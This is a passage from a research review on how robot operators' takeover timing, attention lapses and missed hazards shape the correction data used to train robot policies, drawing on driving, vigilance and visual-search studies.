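Methods for selective labels only partly apply to robots. A takeover changes the robot's next state and, after retraining, its later runs, whereas a judge's decision does not change who the next defendant is. The methods also need assumptions that takeovers may violate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers if labels are missing at random given the recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. If the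 decision maker knows more than the record contains, it obtains only a range of possible answers.

A hazard that no operator reacts to violates the condition that every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines cases where experts all make the same decision, and notes that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to those cases and may be wrong. Reweighting could make the cautious operator's 30 level-4 corrections count as much as 423, but it can't help when there are no corrections to reweight.

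### How the selection changes over training rounds

Retraining changes which states the robot visits, and therefore which states operators can correct in the next round. Kelly and colleagues started from a policy trained on demonstrations because an untrained policy mostly visits states that no longer occur once it has learned the task. For the same reason, they estimated the boundary of the permitted set from only the last quarter of the takeovers, when the policy was most like the final one.

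Early corrections may also show a way of doing the task that the policy later abandons. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared people's actions in about 40,000 recorded steps of human correction with what the finished policy would do in the same states. The policy's actions scored at least as well as the people's, although both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers think the two often solved the task differently, for example by grasping an object from the left or from the right. Corrections that show how to rescue a grasp from the left are of little use to a policy that now grasps from the right.

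In the four-level example, suppose each round of retraining halves the number of drifts while the operator behaves as before. The cautious operator starts 30 corrections at level 4 in the first round, 15 in the second and about 8 in the third, and the total never exceeds 61. The tolerant operator's total approaches 847. More rounds therefore do not make up the cautious operator's shortage at level 4, because each round leaves fewer drifts to correct.

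*Mulligan* (2026) reports that during supervised practice on real robots, the share of recorded frames under human control generally fell from round to round, even though the method deliberately practises situations the policy handles badly. The share may have fallen because the policy drifted less or because corrections became shorter. Person and robot together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 supervised runs across three tasks, leaving about 20 failures.

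The content of corrections also changes. *RaC* (2025) separates the operator's actions into those that return the robot to a familiar state and those that advance the task. In conventionally collected corrections, the ratios of returning to advancing actions were 1 to 3 and 1 to 10, and the share of returning actions fell sharply in later rounds. RaC's collection rules kept the ratio between 1 to 1 and 1 to 2.

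One of those rules ends the run as soon as the operator finishes a correction. Without this rule, the policy would continue from a state that a person helped create and that the policy might never reach alone. Later stages of the task therefore enter the dataset only when the policy reaches them by itself.

Operators may change over the rounds too. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* assumes that they trust a better policy more and wait longer. In its model, each action has a cost c, and the operator takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds a tolerance α:

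Σ c(x_i, a_i) > α, with the sum taken from step t − w to step t

In the experiments, the researchers raised α as training went on, so the delay grew by design. But their human operators also delayed without being told to. Some waited to see whether the vehicle would recover, some did not react in time, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

If the cautious operator had adopted the tolerant operator's probabilities for the second round's 500 drifts, that round would have produced 212 level-4 corrections instead of 15, and 53 failures instead of one. Growing trust could therefore add some of the level-4 corrections that early caution kept out of the dataset. Whether trust grows this way is uncertain, since Wang and colleagues' participants tended to take over earlier when the robot seemed more competent.

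### When the missing states do no harm

The cautious operator made few corrections at level 4, but this matters only if the trained policy reaches level 4. The same operator started 680 corrections at levels 1 and 2, and the policy may learn from these to turn back before it gets near the edge.

Suppose policy A, trained by the cautious operator, goes past level 2 in 1 run in 100 and always fails when it does. Policy B, trained by the tolerant operator, goes past level 2 in 10 runs in 100 and recovers in 8 of them. A is the better policy, with one failure in 100 runs to B's two, even though it can't recover once it passes level 2. Now suppose that in another 5 runs in 100 somebody bumps the table and knocks the cup straight to level 4. If B again recovers four times in five, A fails in 6 runs in 100 and B in 3. In this example, the operator's caution during training did no harm as long as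 only the policy's own errors could bring the cup to the edge.

Kelly and colleagues tested how well a policy drives when it starts in less familiar states. They placed their simulated car inside or outside the estimated permitted set, excluding unrealistically dangerous positions in both cases. Per kilometre, the policy had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times when it started inside the set, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started outside. Some of the difference may arise because the outside positions were harder for any driver, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing corrections.

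Some tasks also require the robot to go where operators are most likely to take over. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with RLIF, the method that penalises the action before each takeover. A programmed operator stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The policy learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Similarly, a policy that keeps the cup far from the edge works well for carrying it across the table, but fails if the task is to put it on a coaster at the edge.

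## How much do operators differ in when they take over?

The four-level example used invented takeover probabilities for its cautious and tolerant operators. Counting takeovers is not enough to measure how much real operators differ. If one operator takes over 40 times in a week and another 10 times, the first may be more cautious or may have had a worse robot. Their robots also come to differ over time, because each operator's corrections are used to retrain the policy that the operator then watches.

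### Why everyone should watch the same run

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected records of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers whose cars had systems that assist with steering and speed. They drove 99 car models on different roads, so a driver who took over often may just have had a car that braked late. The logged moment of a takeover also depends partly on the car. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

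Operators who train robots in real time in a laboratory also see different robot behavior from one another. In the Q-OIL study, the robot started each task from the same position for all eight participants, but each participant trained a separate policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues also fitted one progress rule to all participants, so their model does not estimate how much individual thresholds differ.

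A fairer way to compare operators is to show them all the same recorded run and note when each would take over, since they all see the same events before deciding. The method can't measure how their timing affects the dataset, because the recording doesn't change in response to a takeover.

### Novices and experts in the same tunnels

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) used recordings to compare 27 people from Monash University and CSIRO, an Australian research agency. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. They saw the view from its cameras and a map that grew as it moved. Their goal was to help the robot explore as much as possible within a time limit.

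Each participant watched all four runs, and every run contained a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow tunnel or at a dead end. Participants who thought the robot needed help could step in once per run by placing a waypoint, a spot for the robot to drive to, and the run ended there. The robot still does the driving, so this is not quite a takeover, but the participant faces the same decision about when to step in.

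Novices took over earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who waited until closer to the planned failure. The novices' timing also varied less.

| Group | People | When they stepped in | Average confidence (1 to 10) | Area explored afterwards, compared with the robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | Earlier | 7.0 | No clear difference |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later | 4.17 | More |
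| Experienced | 5 | Later | 6.8 | More |

Jiang and colleagues report the size of each effect as partial eta squared. It compares the variation due to one factor (a sum of squares, SS) with the variation that no factor explains:

η_p² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_unexplained)

The value was 0.10 for expertise and 0.31 for the choice of run, so which run people watched mattered more than how experienced they were. Novices were early by a similar amount in all four runs.

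If the analysis uses seconds, as the study's plot does, the sums of squares imply that novices stepped in roughly 70 seconds earlier on average than intermediate and experienced participants taken as one group. But takeover times also varied among people with similar experience who watched the same run, with a standard deviation of about 107 seconds. If the times follow bell curves with that spread, a randomly chosen novice would step in before a randomly chosen participant from the other groups only about two times in three.

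Participants' explanations suggest why the groups differed. Novices pointed to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck because it sometimes freed itself. After one run, an experienced participant thought the robot would probably have corrected itself if given more time.

So the experienced participants may have waited because they expected the robot to recover, without being any more willing to let it fail. The timings alone cannot confirm this, because separating participants' sensitivity to failure from their threshold for intervening also requires the rate of needless interventions. The study gives no such rate, since every run contained a failure.

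### Did waiting help?

Jiang and colleagues tested what each waypoint achieved by continuing the simulation from the point where the participant had stepped in. Robots helped by intermediate and experienced participants explored more than the robot did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In the third run, the robot did better without help, and few participants noticed the mistake it actually made.

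This does not prove that patience helped, because the area explored also depends on where people put the waypoint, and novices were worse at this too. In the first run, both novices and intermediate participants sent the robot into the narrow tunnel.

Novices were about as confident as experienced participants, although their help achieved less, so a team could not tell whose judgment to rely on by asking operators how sure they were. However, only 19 of the 27 participants rated their confidence. The paper's F statistic for the difference between groups, 23.29, also looks too high. The reported averages and spreads imply about 9, which would still be significant.

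Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. The preference appeared stronger among novices, but expertise had no significant effect on it, so the study gives little support for designing separate interfaces for novices and experts.

### How strong is the evidence that novices are early?

With only five experienced participants, one unusual person could noticeably change that group's average. The analysis also seems to have treated the 108 takeover times as if each came from a different person, when 27 people each watched four runs and one impatient person could contribute four early times. The paper reports 96 degrees of freedom, which is what this treatment would give: 108 times minus the 12 combinations of run and expertise.

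The effect of this depends on how consistent people are. Let ρ be the correlation between two times from the same person, after allowing for the run and the person's expertise. The reported F for expertise is 5.35, and a version that allows for repeated runs would be roughly

F = 5.35 / (1 + 3ρ)

With three groups and 27 people in total, there are 24 degrees of freedom for error, so F must exceed 3.40 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The result is therefore significant only if ρ is below about 0.19. The more each person's timing reflects a stable personal style, the weaker the evidence that novices as a group take over early.

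### One operator, five viewings

The CSIRO study showed each recording to each person only once, so it could not measure how much a person's response to the same run varies between viewings. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over.

For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. One operator was much less consistent, with 39 per cent of takeovers differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

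If a cup is moving towards the edge of a table at one centimetre a second, a takeover 3.3 seconds later lets it travel more than three centimetres further before the correction starts. A delay of a third of a second would hardly matter. The longer delay can also affect how a learning algorithm labels the robot's actions. Sirius discards only about the last two seconds of robot actions before a takeover, so if the operator is 3.3 seconds late, it treats some of the actions that led to the problem as ordinary robot behaviour.

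Not all differences between operators are therefore stable differences in caution. Suppose an operator's timing in a given run is the average for that run, plus a personal habit, plus chance variation from viewing to viewing. If habits vary between people with variance σ_h² and chance adds variance σ_c², the share of the differences between people that reflects habit, after averaging n viewings each, is

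share due to habit = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_c² / n)

If habit and chance have equal variances, habit accounts for half of the differences between operators after one viewing and 83 per cent after five. A team that rates an operator as cautious after a single viewing may mostly be measuring chance.

Habitual and random differences in takeover timing also affect the dataset differently. An operator who habitually takes over early will keep supplying corrections from mild states, however many runs they supervise, while one whose timing varies will sometimes take over late and supply a correction from a worse state.

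Zhang and colleagues' figures are better evidence that this variation exists than of how large it usually is. The researchers tested only two people and do not explain how they calculated the differences in timing. After the first viewing, the operators knew how each video ended, which might have led them to mark an earlier moment when they watched it again. Because they only marked a moment in a video, the figures leave out any variation in how quickly people reach for the controls.

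### What might make one operator more cautious than another?

Some operators may take over earlier because they would do the task differently themselves. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, model a driver who gradually collects evidence against the automation. At each step, the evidence E grows according to U, a measure of how far the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead differ from what the driver would have chosen. U also grows if the car is running late. Leaving out random noise,

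E(t) = E(t − 1) + d × U(t)

The driver takes over once E reaches a personal limit E*. Drivers can differ in this limit, in the rate d at which they collect evidence, and in their initial distrust E(0). When the car follows closely, a driver who normally keeps a long gap will therefore take over sooner than one who also follows closely, even if both have the same limit.

It is hard to tell these causes apart from the time of a takeover. If U stays constant, the driver takes over after

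(E* − E(0)) / (d × U)

steps. Someone who collects evidence twice as fast but needs twice as much of it will take over at the same moment. When Zhong and colleagues fitted the model to drivers in a simulator, the estimated limit and rate did tend to rise together, and the data did little to narrow down the starting level of distrust. The experiment included 34 takeovers in 48 automated drives, so takeovers were common, but it does not show which of the three quantities made drivers differ.

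Wang and Zhou's road data give some support to the idea that people compare the automation with human driving. Takeovers were more likely when the car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. But the model described an average driver, and adding this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

Trust probably matters too. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* cites a finding that drivers who trusted an automated system less were more likely to switch it off. What people hear beforehand can also change their trust. In a simulator experiment, drivers who had read reassuring information about an automated car took over later in an emergency than drivers who had read discouraging information. A robot team could therefore unintentionally shift its operators' thresholds by how it describes a new policy.

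*Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, a survey of 277 drivers, links lower trust to higher perceived risk and less confidence in one's own abilities. However, the survey measured intentions, and drivers may behave differently at the wheel.

The evidence on personality and age is weaker. The review of take-over times cites a finding that extraverted drivers respond faster, but *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* describes the influence of personality as poorly understood. It also cites studies in which trust in automated cars rose with age, fell with age or had no significant relation to it. A team would have little basis for predicting an operator's threshold from personality or age.

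### Instructions, pay and liability

A team can control its instructions to operators more easily than their personalities. *MILE* (2025) gave people no instructions on how often to take over, and they did so around 30 to 40 per cent of the time, while Teegavarapu and colleagues told participants what to look out for. Comparing the two studies' takeover rates would not reveal the effect of the instructions, because the robots and tasks also differed. Measuring that effect would require giving two groups different instructions and showing them the same recordings.

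Pay should affect when operators take over, because it changes how much each kind of mistake costs them. An operator who loses money for every broken cup has a reason to take over early, while one paid for each run the robot finishes alone has a reason to wait. Zhong and colleagues paid participants a cash bonus for arriving on time, but withheld part of it for lateness and all of it for speeding or crashing. The speed limit applied only to manual driving, so taking over exposed participants to the speeding penalty. Neither this experiment nor the block-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much pay changes behaviour, because each used a single bonus scheme for all its participants.

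There is even less evidence on legal liability. In the closest study, *Willingness to take responsibility*, participants decided whether to take over from a car that was about to sacrifice either its driver or pedestrians. When the driver was at risk, women and younger people left the car in control more often in the video version of the survey, but not in the text version. When pedestrians were at risk, neither sex nor age made a significant difference. The crashes were imagined and had no legal consequences for the participants, so the results are weak evidence of how an operator who might have to pay for a damaged robot would act.

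### Are novices early in other tasks?

Research on automated cars seems at first to contradict the tunnel study. According to the review of take-over times, people with less experience of automated driving take longer to take over but get faster with practice. In *Highly automated driving*, people who drove more kilometres a year were more likely to succeed in a critical takeover, but age and years with a licence made no significant difference.

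Much of the driving research, however, measures how quickly people regain control after the car asks them to, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured when people chose to step in without being asked. A novice could decide quickly that something is wrong but be slow to act on it. When a robot is stuck in a tunnel, a few extra seconds at the controls hardly matter, so a novice who decides early still takes over early. When a cup is slipping from a gripper, the same delay may mean that no correction happens at all. Novices might therefore step in early when a problem develops slowly but late when it is sudden.

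Whether experienced operators take over earlier or later than novices could also depend on what they have learned. An operator who knows that a robot often frees itself has reason to wait, but one who knows that a slight wobble usually comes before a dropped cup has reason to act while a novice still sees nothing wrong. The tunnel runs may have favoured the first kind of knowledge, because a stuck robot lost time but did not cause an accident.

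Comparing hazards fairly would also require varying their order. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a driving experiment, a pedestrian hazard produced longer and more variable responses than the other scenario. But the pedestrian always appeared earlier, so drivers' having had less practice may partly explain the difference.

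## How does attention change what gets corrected?

An operator with good judgment still won't correct the robot if they are reading a message when the cup starts to slide. A high threshold for intervening leaves mild states out of the dataset, whereas the states missed through inattention depend on factors such as how long the operator has been working, what else they have to do and where they are looking.

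### Lapses and thresholds

Suppose the cautious operator from the four-level example looks away a fifth of the time. The effect on the dataset depends on how long each lapse lasts. A long lapse hides a whole drift, while a short one hides only a single level, so the operator may miss the cup at level 2 and notice it at level 3. The table shows where corrections start in 1,000 drifts.

| Operator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Failures |
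|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, always watching | 200 | 480 | 288 | 30 | 2 |
| Cautious, long lapses | 160 | 384 | 230 | 24 | 201 |
| Cautious, short lapses | 160 | 403 | 314 | 93 | 29 |
| Tolerant, always watching | 20 | 98 | 353 | 423 | 106 |

Long lapses remove a fifth of the corrections at every level, so the mix stays the same and the dataset looks as if an attentive operator had watched 800 drifts. An operator with long lapses allows almost twice as many failures as the tolerant operator but supplies hardly any level-4 corrections. Short lapses act more like a higher threshold, because they move some corrections to later levels.

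*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* models a distracted operator as having a higher tolerance α for accumulated error. This suits short lapses in attention but not an operator who has left the room, because in the formula a large enough error always triggers a takeover.

### Reaction delay

Even an attentive operator needs time to react. If the robot moves at speed v and the operator takes control τ seconds after noticing a problem, the recorded correction starts late by a distance of

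d = v × τ

A robot moving at 0.2 metres a second travels 20 centimetres before an operator with a one-second reaction time starts to correct it. Liu and colleagues allowed two seconds for their Sirius operator, in which the robot would travel 40 centimetres.

Delay also prevents some corrections altogether. If the operator notices the cup 30 centimetres from the edge while it is moving at 0.2 metres a second, it falls after 1.5 seconds. An operator who reacts in one second starts correcting with 10 centimetres to spare, but one who needs two seconds is too late. At half the speed, both would save the cup. As reactions slow, the dataset therefore loses corrections of the fastest failures first.

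The handover can also take time. In one set-up, *I3L* (2026), a system for correcting mobile robots, shifts control gradually from the policy's commands to the operator's over two seconds. If those commands were speeds, a robot moving at 0.2 metres a second would travel another 20 centimetres after the operator told it to stop.

People also react faster when they expect something to happen. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes for hazards, and a warning sounded as a hazard began. They responded after 0.28 seconds on average when every scene contained a hazard and after 1.67 seconds when only half did. The robot above would travel 28 centimetres in the extra 1.39 seconds. But the two averages come from separate experiments that also differed in how reliable the warnings were.

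*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measured how much late corrections reduced the performance of a simulated humanoid robot trained with HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size. The trained policy's average reward was 4,165 after low delays, 3,714 after average delays and 3,343 after high delays. A program supervised the robot because the humanoid was too hard for people to control, and raising the program's tolerance for error delayed its corrections. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the effect of corrections that a distracted person never makes.

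### Time on shift

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed more submarines the longer they kept watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a clock test that Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, and some sessions lasted two hours.

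Mackworth's participants missed more skips after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes and then more slowly. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, but telling them to expect more signals at a particular time did not help.

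*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews three explanations for why people miss more as a task goes on. Their thresholds may rise, their sensitivity may fall, or they may stop paying attention for a while. Each would affect a robot's dataset differently. A rising threshold would shift corrections towards more dangerous states, as with the tolerant operator, while long lapses would remove corrections at every level of danger.

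The evidence does not settle the matter. Studies up to the 1970s mostly found a rising threshold, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well. Critics replied that people in easy tasks raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. A rising threshold then reduces only the correct detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

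Declining attention would affect some corrections more than others. Klein and Feltmate cite an earlier conclusion that detection declines over time for brief signals but not for signals that stay in view. A cup left too close to the edge stays there, whereas a slipping gripper gives only a moment's warning. If the conclusion applies to robot operators, they would mainly miss sudden failures during a long shift, and the dataset would contain fewer corrections of them. Operators would also start correcting lasting failures later, because reaction times lengthen during prolonged monitoring.

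Operators may tire less in this way early in a robot's training, because they have to act so often. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the misses and the slowing. Frequent takeovers might have a similar effect. If so, the effect would fade as the policy improved and the operator took over less often.

### Rare failures and improving policies

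People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been working. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

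Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

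Some of this shift makes sense, because the best threshold also rises as danger becomes rarer. But some misses may come from wandering attention rather than a deliberate change of threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering and a higher threshold both reduce correct responses and false alarms, so it is hard to tell them apart using response counts alone.

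Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Robot operators get similar feedback whenever they leave the robot alone and it succeeds. If they take over, they don't learn whether it would have recovered. Operators may therefore learn from experience to wait, although nobody has yet tested this on robot operators.

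In human-gated learning, the low-prevalence effect would make operators miss a larger share of failures as the policy improves. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs in each training round and Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates apply. In an early round, half the runs fail, and the operator corrects 465 of the 500 failures. In a later round, 10 runs fail and the operator corrects 7. Between the two rounds, the number of corrections falls by a factor of about 66, compared with 50 for failures.

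The robot is still much safer than before, and the operator misses only 3 failures instead of 35. But the misses now matter more for training, because the remaining failures are the ones earlier corrections did not fix, and the team has few examples of them.

Some kinds of failure can also be extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If a robot fails in a certain way once in 1,000 runs, a team that wants 50 corrections of that failure needs about 54,000 runs if operators notice 92 per cent of the failures, and about 185,000 if they notice 27 per cent.

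Watching a robot move is more like watching a moving road scene than searching a still image. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe report that people miss more road hazards in moving scenes when hazards are rare. Caruso and colleagues note that the effect appeared in this task only when participants received feedback.

Direct evidence from robot operators is limited. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* does not report how often its human supervisors reacted too late, or whether this happened more as the policy improved. Wang and colleagues even found that people took over earlier, not later, from a robot that seemed more competent. To test this directly, researchers could show the same operators policies with different failure rates, plant failures at known times, and count how many the operators miss.

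### Complacency and the Tempe crash

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, often because it has seemed reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, finds that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. A team that gives its operators other work because the robot now rarely needs help would create these conditions.

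Supervision can fail completely. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

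The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds and 35 centimetres in 0.02 seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

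The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Since the distraction lasted the whole trip, the crash is not evidence of a vigilance decrement, and one crash cannot show how often operators stop watching. It does show that a takeover in the log doesn't prove the operator was supervising, and that a correction starting 35 centimetres before a collision contains no information about how to avoid it.

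### One operator, several robots

An operator who supervises several robots has to look away from most of them. Suppose the operator watches N robots in turn, for g seconds each, and a failure leaves w seconds in which noticing it would still be soon enough. The chance of noticing it in time is

min[1, (g + w) / (N × g)]

An operator who watches ten robots in turn, for three seconds each, is away from each robot for 27 seconds at a time. The operator will always correct a slow drift that leaves 30 seconds to intervene, provided they recognise it, but will correct a slip that leaves two seconds only about 17 per cent of the time. The dataset would then contain mostly slow failures, even if sudden ones were just as common.

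People divide their attention unevenly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when signals can appear in several places, observers favour the places where signals are most likely. A robot operator might likewise watch the robot that failed last and miss the first failure of one that has worked well all day. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether extra displays worsen the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. One study with three displays found a decline from the first signal. Others used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout.

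In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's gaze as they watched videos of two robots working at the same time, with three camera views of each. Participants then explained why they had looked from one view to another. Some gaze patterns were common to several participants, while others varied between people and scenes. Earlier research they cite links gaze partly to how conspicuous something is, so a robot that drops things noisily may draw attention away from one that fails quietly. Participants could not take control of the robots, so the study did not test how attention affects corrections.

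Correcting one robot also takes attention away from the others. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 participants controlled a robot arm while doing a monitoring task. They rated their workload at 32.5 on average with a joystick and at 18.3 when they directed the arm partly with their gaze. The monitoring task also slowed their work with the arm less when they used gaze control than when they used the joystick. Easier controls might therefore leave operators more attention for the other robots, though the study did not measure missed takeovers.

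Many teams use alerts so that operators don't have to watch everything. Suppose an alarm detects 80 of every 100 failures, and the operator corrects 95 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the rest. The dataset then contains 76 corrections that followed an alert and 4 that did not. The failures the alarm misses make up a fifth of all failures but only a twentieth of the corrections, so they are underrepresented in the training data. Visual cues also only partly control where operators look. In *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025), operators of a simulated robot mostly looked at the part of the view that the system emphasised, but other things sometimes caught their attention.

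Software can also choose which operator responds. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) presents a system that assigns each failure to an operator based on skills, past performance and workload. This may produce better corrections and leave fewer failures waiting. But if one operator receives nearly all the gripper failures and another nearly all the navigation failures, the policy learns each kind of recovery mostly from one operator.

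## Which hazards do operators fail to recognise?

An operator who watches the whole run and is quick to take over can still leave a dangerous state uncorrected because it doesn't look dangerous. For example, a robot arm might carry a cup along a safe route while gripping it almost hard enough to crack it, and on a screen that grip looks much like a gentle one.

Alert operators can miss hazards for several reasons. The table gives an invented example of each.

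| Why the operator does not take over | What is happening | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The interface does not show the hazard | An arm wipes a table hard enough to damage it | An arm wiping a table |
| The operator sees the hazard but does not understand it | A humanoid leans so far forward that it is about to fall | A humanoid reaching for a drill |
| The harm comes later | A connector that the arm has not pushed in fully will work loose next week | A finished part |
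| The operator cannot foresee the next movement | An arm pushing on a stuck drawer will lurch when the drawer gives way | An arm standing still |
| Nothing has gone wrong so far | An arm carries soup over a keyboard for the fiftieth time | A routine delivery |

### Hazards that the interface does not show

If the dangerous and harmless versions of a situation look the same to the operator, the operator's sensitivity is zero, and they take over equally often in both. Suppose an arm wipes a table 1,000 times and presses too hard in 100. An operator who takes over in 5 per cent of wipes corrects 5 hard ones and 45 others. A more cautious operator who takes over in 30 per cent corrects 30 hard ones and 270 others, so nine in ten corrections still start from a harmless wipe. The operator also cannot tell whether their own wiping is any gentler.

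*Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026), a paper on robot hands, notes that small errors in remote control can produce excessive force and that operators may struggle to correct them without feeling the contact.

Yan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-F*, tested how much it helps to feel the contact. Their operators moved a small arm by hand and a robot copied its movements. When something resisted the robot, motors in the small arm pushed back against the operator's hand. The system has no force sensor and instead measures how far the robot's hand is from where the operator told it to go:

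Δ = target position − actual position

A robot hand pressing on a table cannot reach a target below the surface, so Δ grows as the operator pushes harder. A fast-moving robot also lags behind its target, so the system weakens the feedback as the speed v rises. With a constant α that sets the overall strength,

feedback = √[α × |Δ|² / (1 + v²)]

In a simulated wiping task, operators succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts without feedback and 100 per cent with it. They failed mainly because they pressed so hard that one of the robot's joints buckled and triggered an error. In a block-stacking task, feedback raised operators' success rate from 72 to 96 per cent. It helped them judge depth by letting them feel when the robot touched something.

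Objects can also block the view. In one task in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robot pushes a plug into a socket, and the plug hides the holes on contact. A plug jammed against the faceplate then looks much like one that is about to slide in, and the operators could not feel the difference. The task tests policies, so the paper does not show how often operators confuse the two.

Yan and colleagues asked operators to use a robot to put a can into a hole behind a cardboard screen that obstructed their view. Operators with force feedback felt their way around and always succeeded, while those using another controller without feedback succeeded half the time. The two controllers also steered the robot differently, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

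Remote driving creates a similar problem. A driver in a car can feel the wheels start to slip, but a remote operator may have only video. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) calls this a "physical disconnection" between operator and vehicle. Showing the missing information on the screen may not be enough. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), several remote vehicle operators reported that the live video took up most of their attention and that they might miss a warning sign at the edge of the display. A robot operator could overlook a force gauge in the corner for the same reason.

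### Visible hazards that operators do not understand

A humanoid can be about to fall while its weight is still above its feet, because its speed matters as well as its position. Engineers often use a simplified model in which the robot has to put its foot at a particular place, the capture point, to come to rest. If x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v its speed, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

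capture point = x + v × √(z / g)

Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 90 centimetres high, 5 centimetres behind the toes, and moving forward at 20 centimetres a second. The capture point is then 6 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass and 1 centimetre beyond the toes. In this model the robot will fall unless it takes a step or finds support, although someone watching it might see only a slight lean.

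Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, describe falls at a 2015 contest in which remote operators guided robots through disaster-response tasks. Robots often pushed or pulled themselves over, without any outside disturbance. One robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. Warnings based on the position of the centre of mass usually came too late because they left out its speed.

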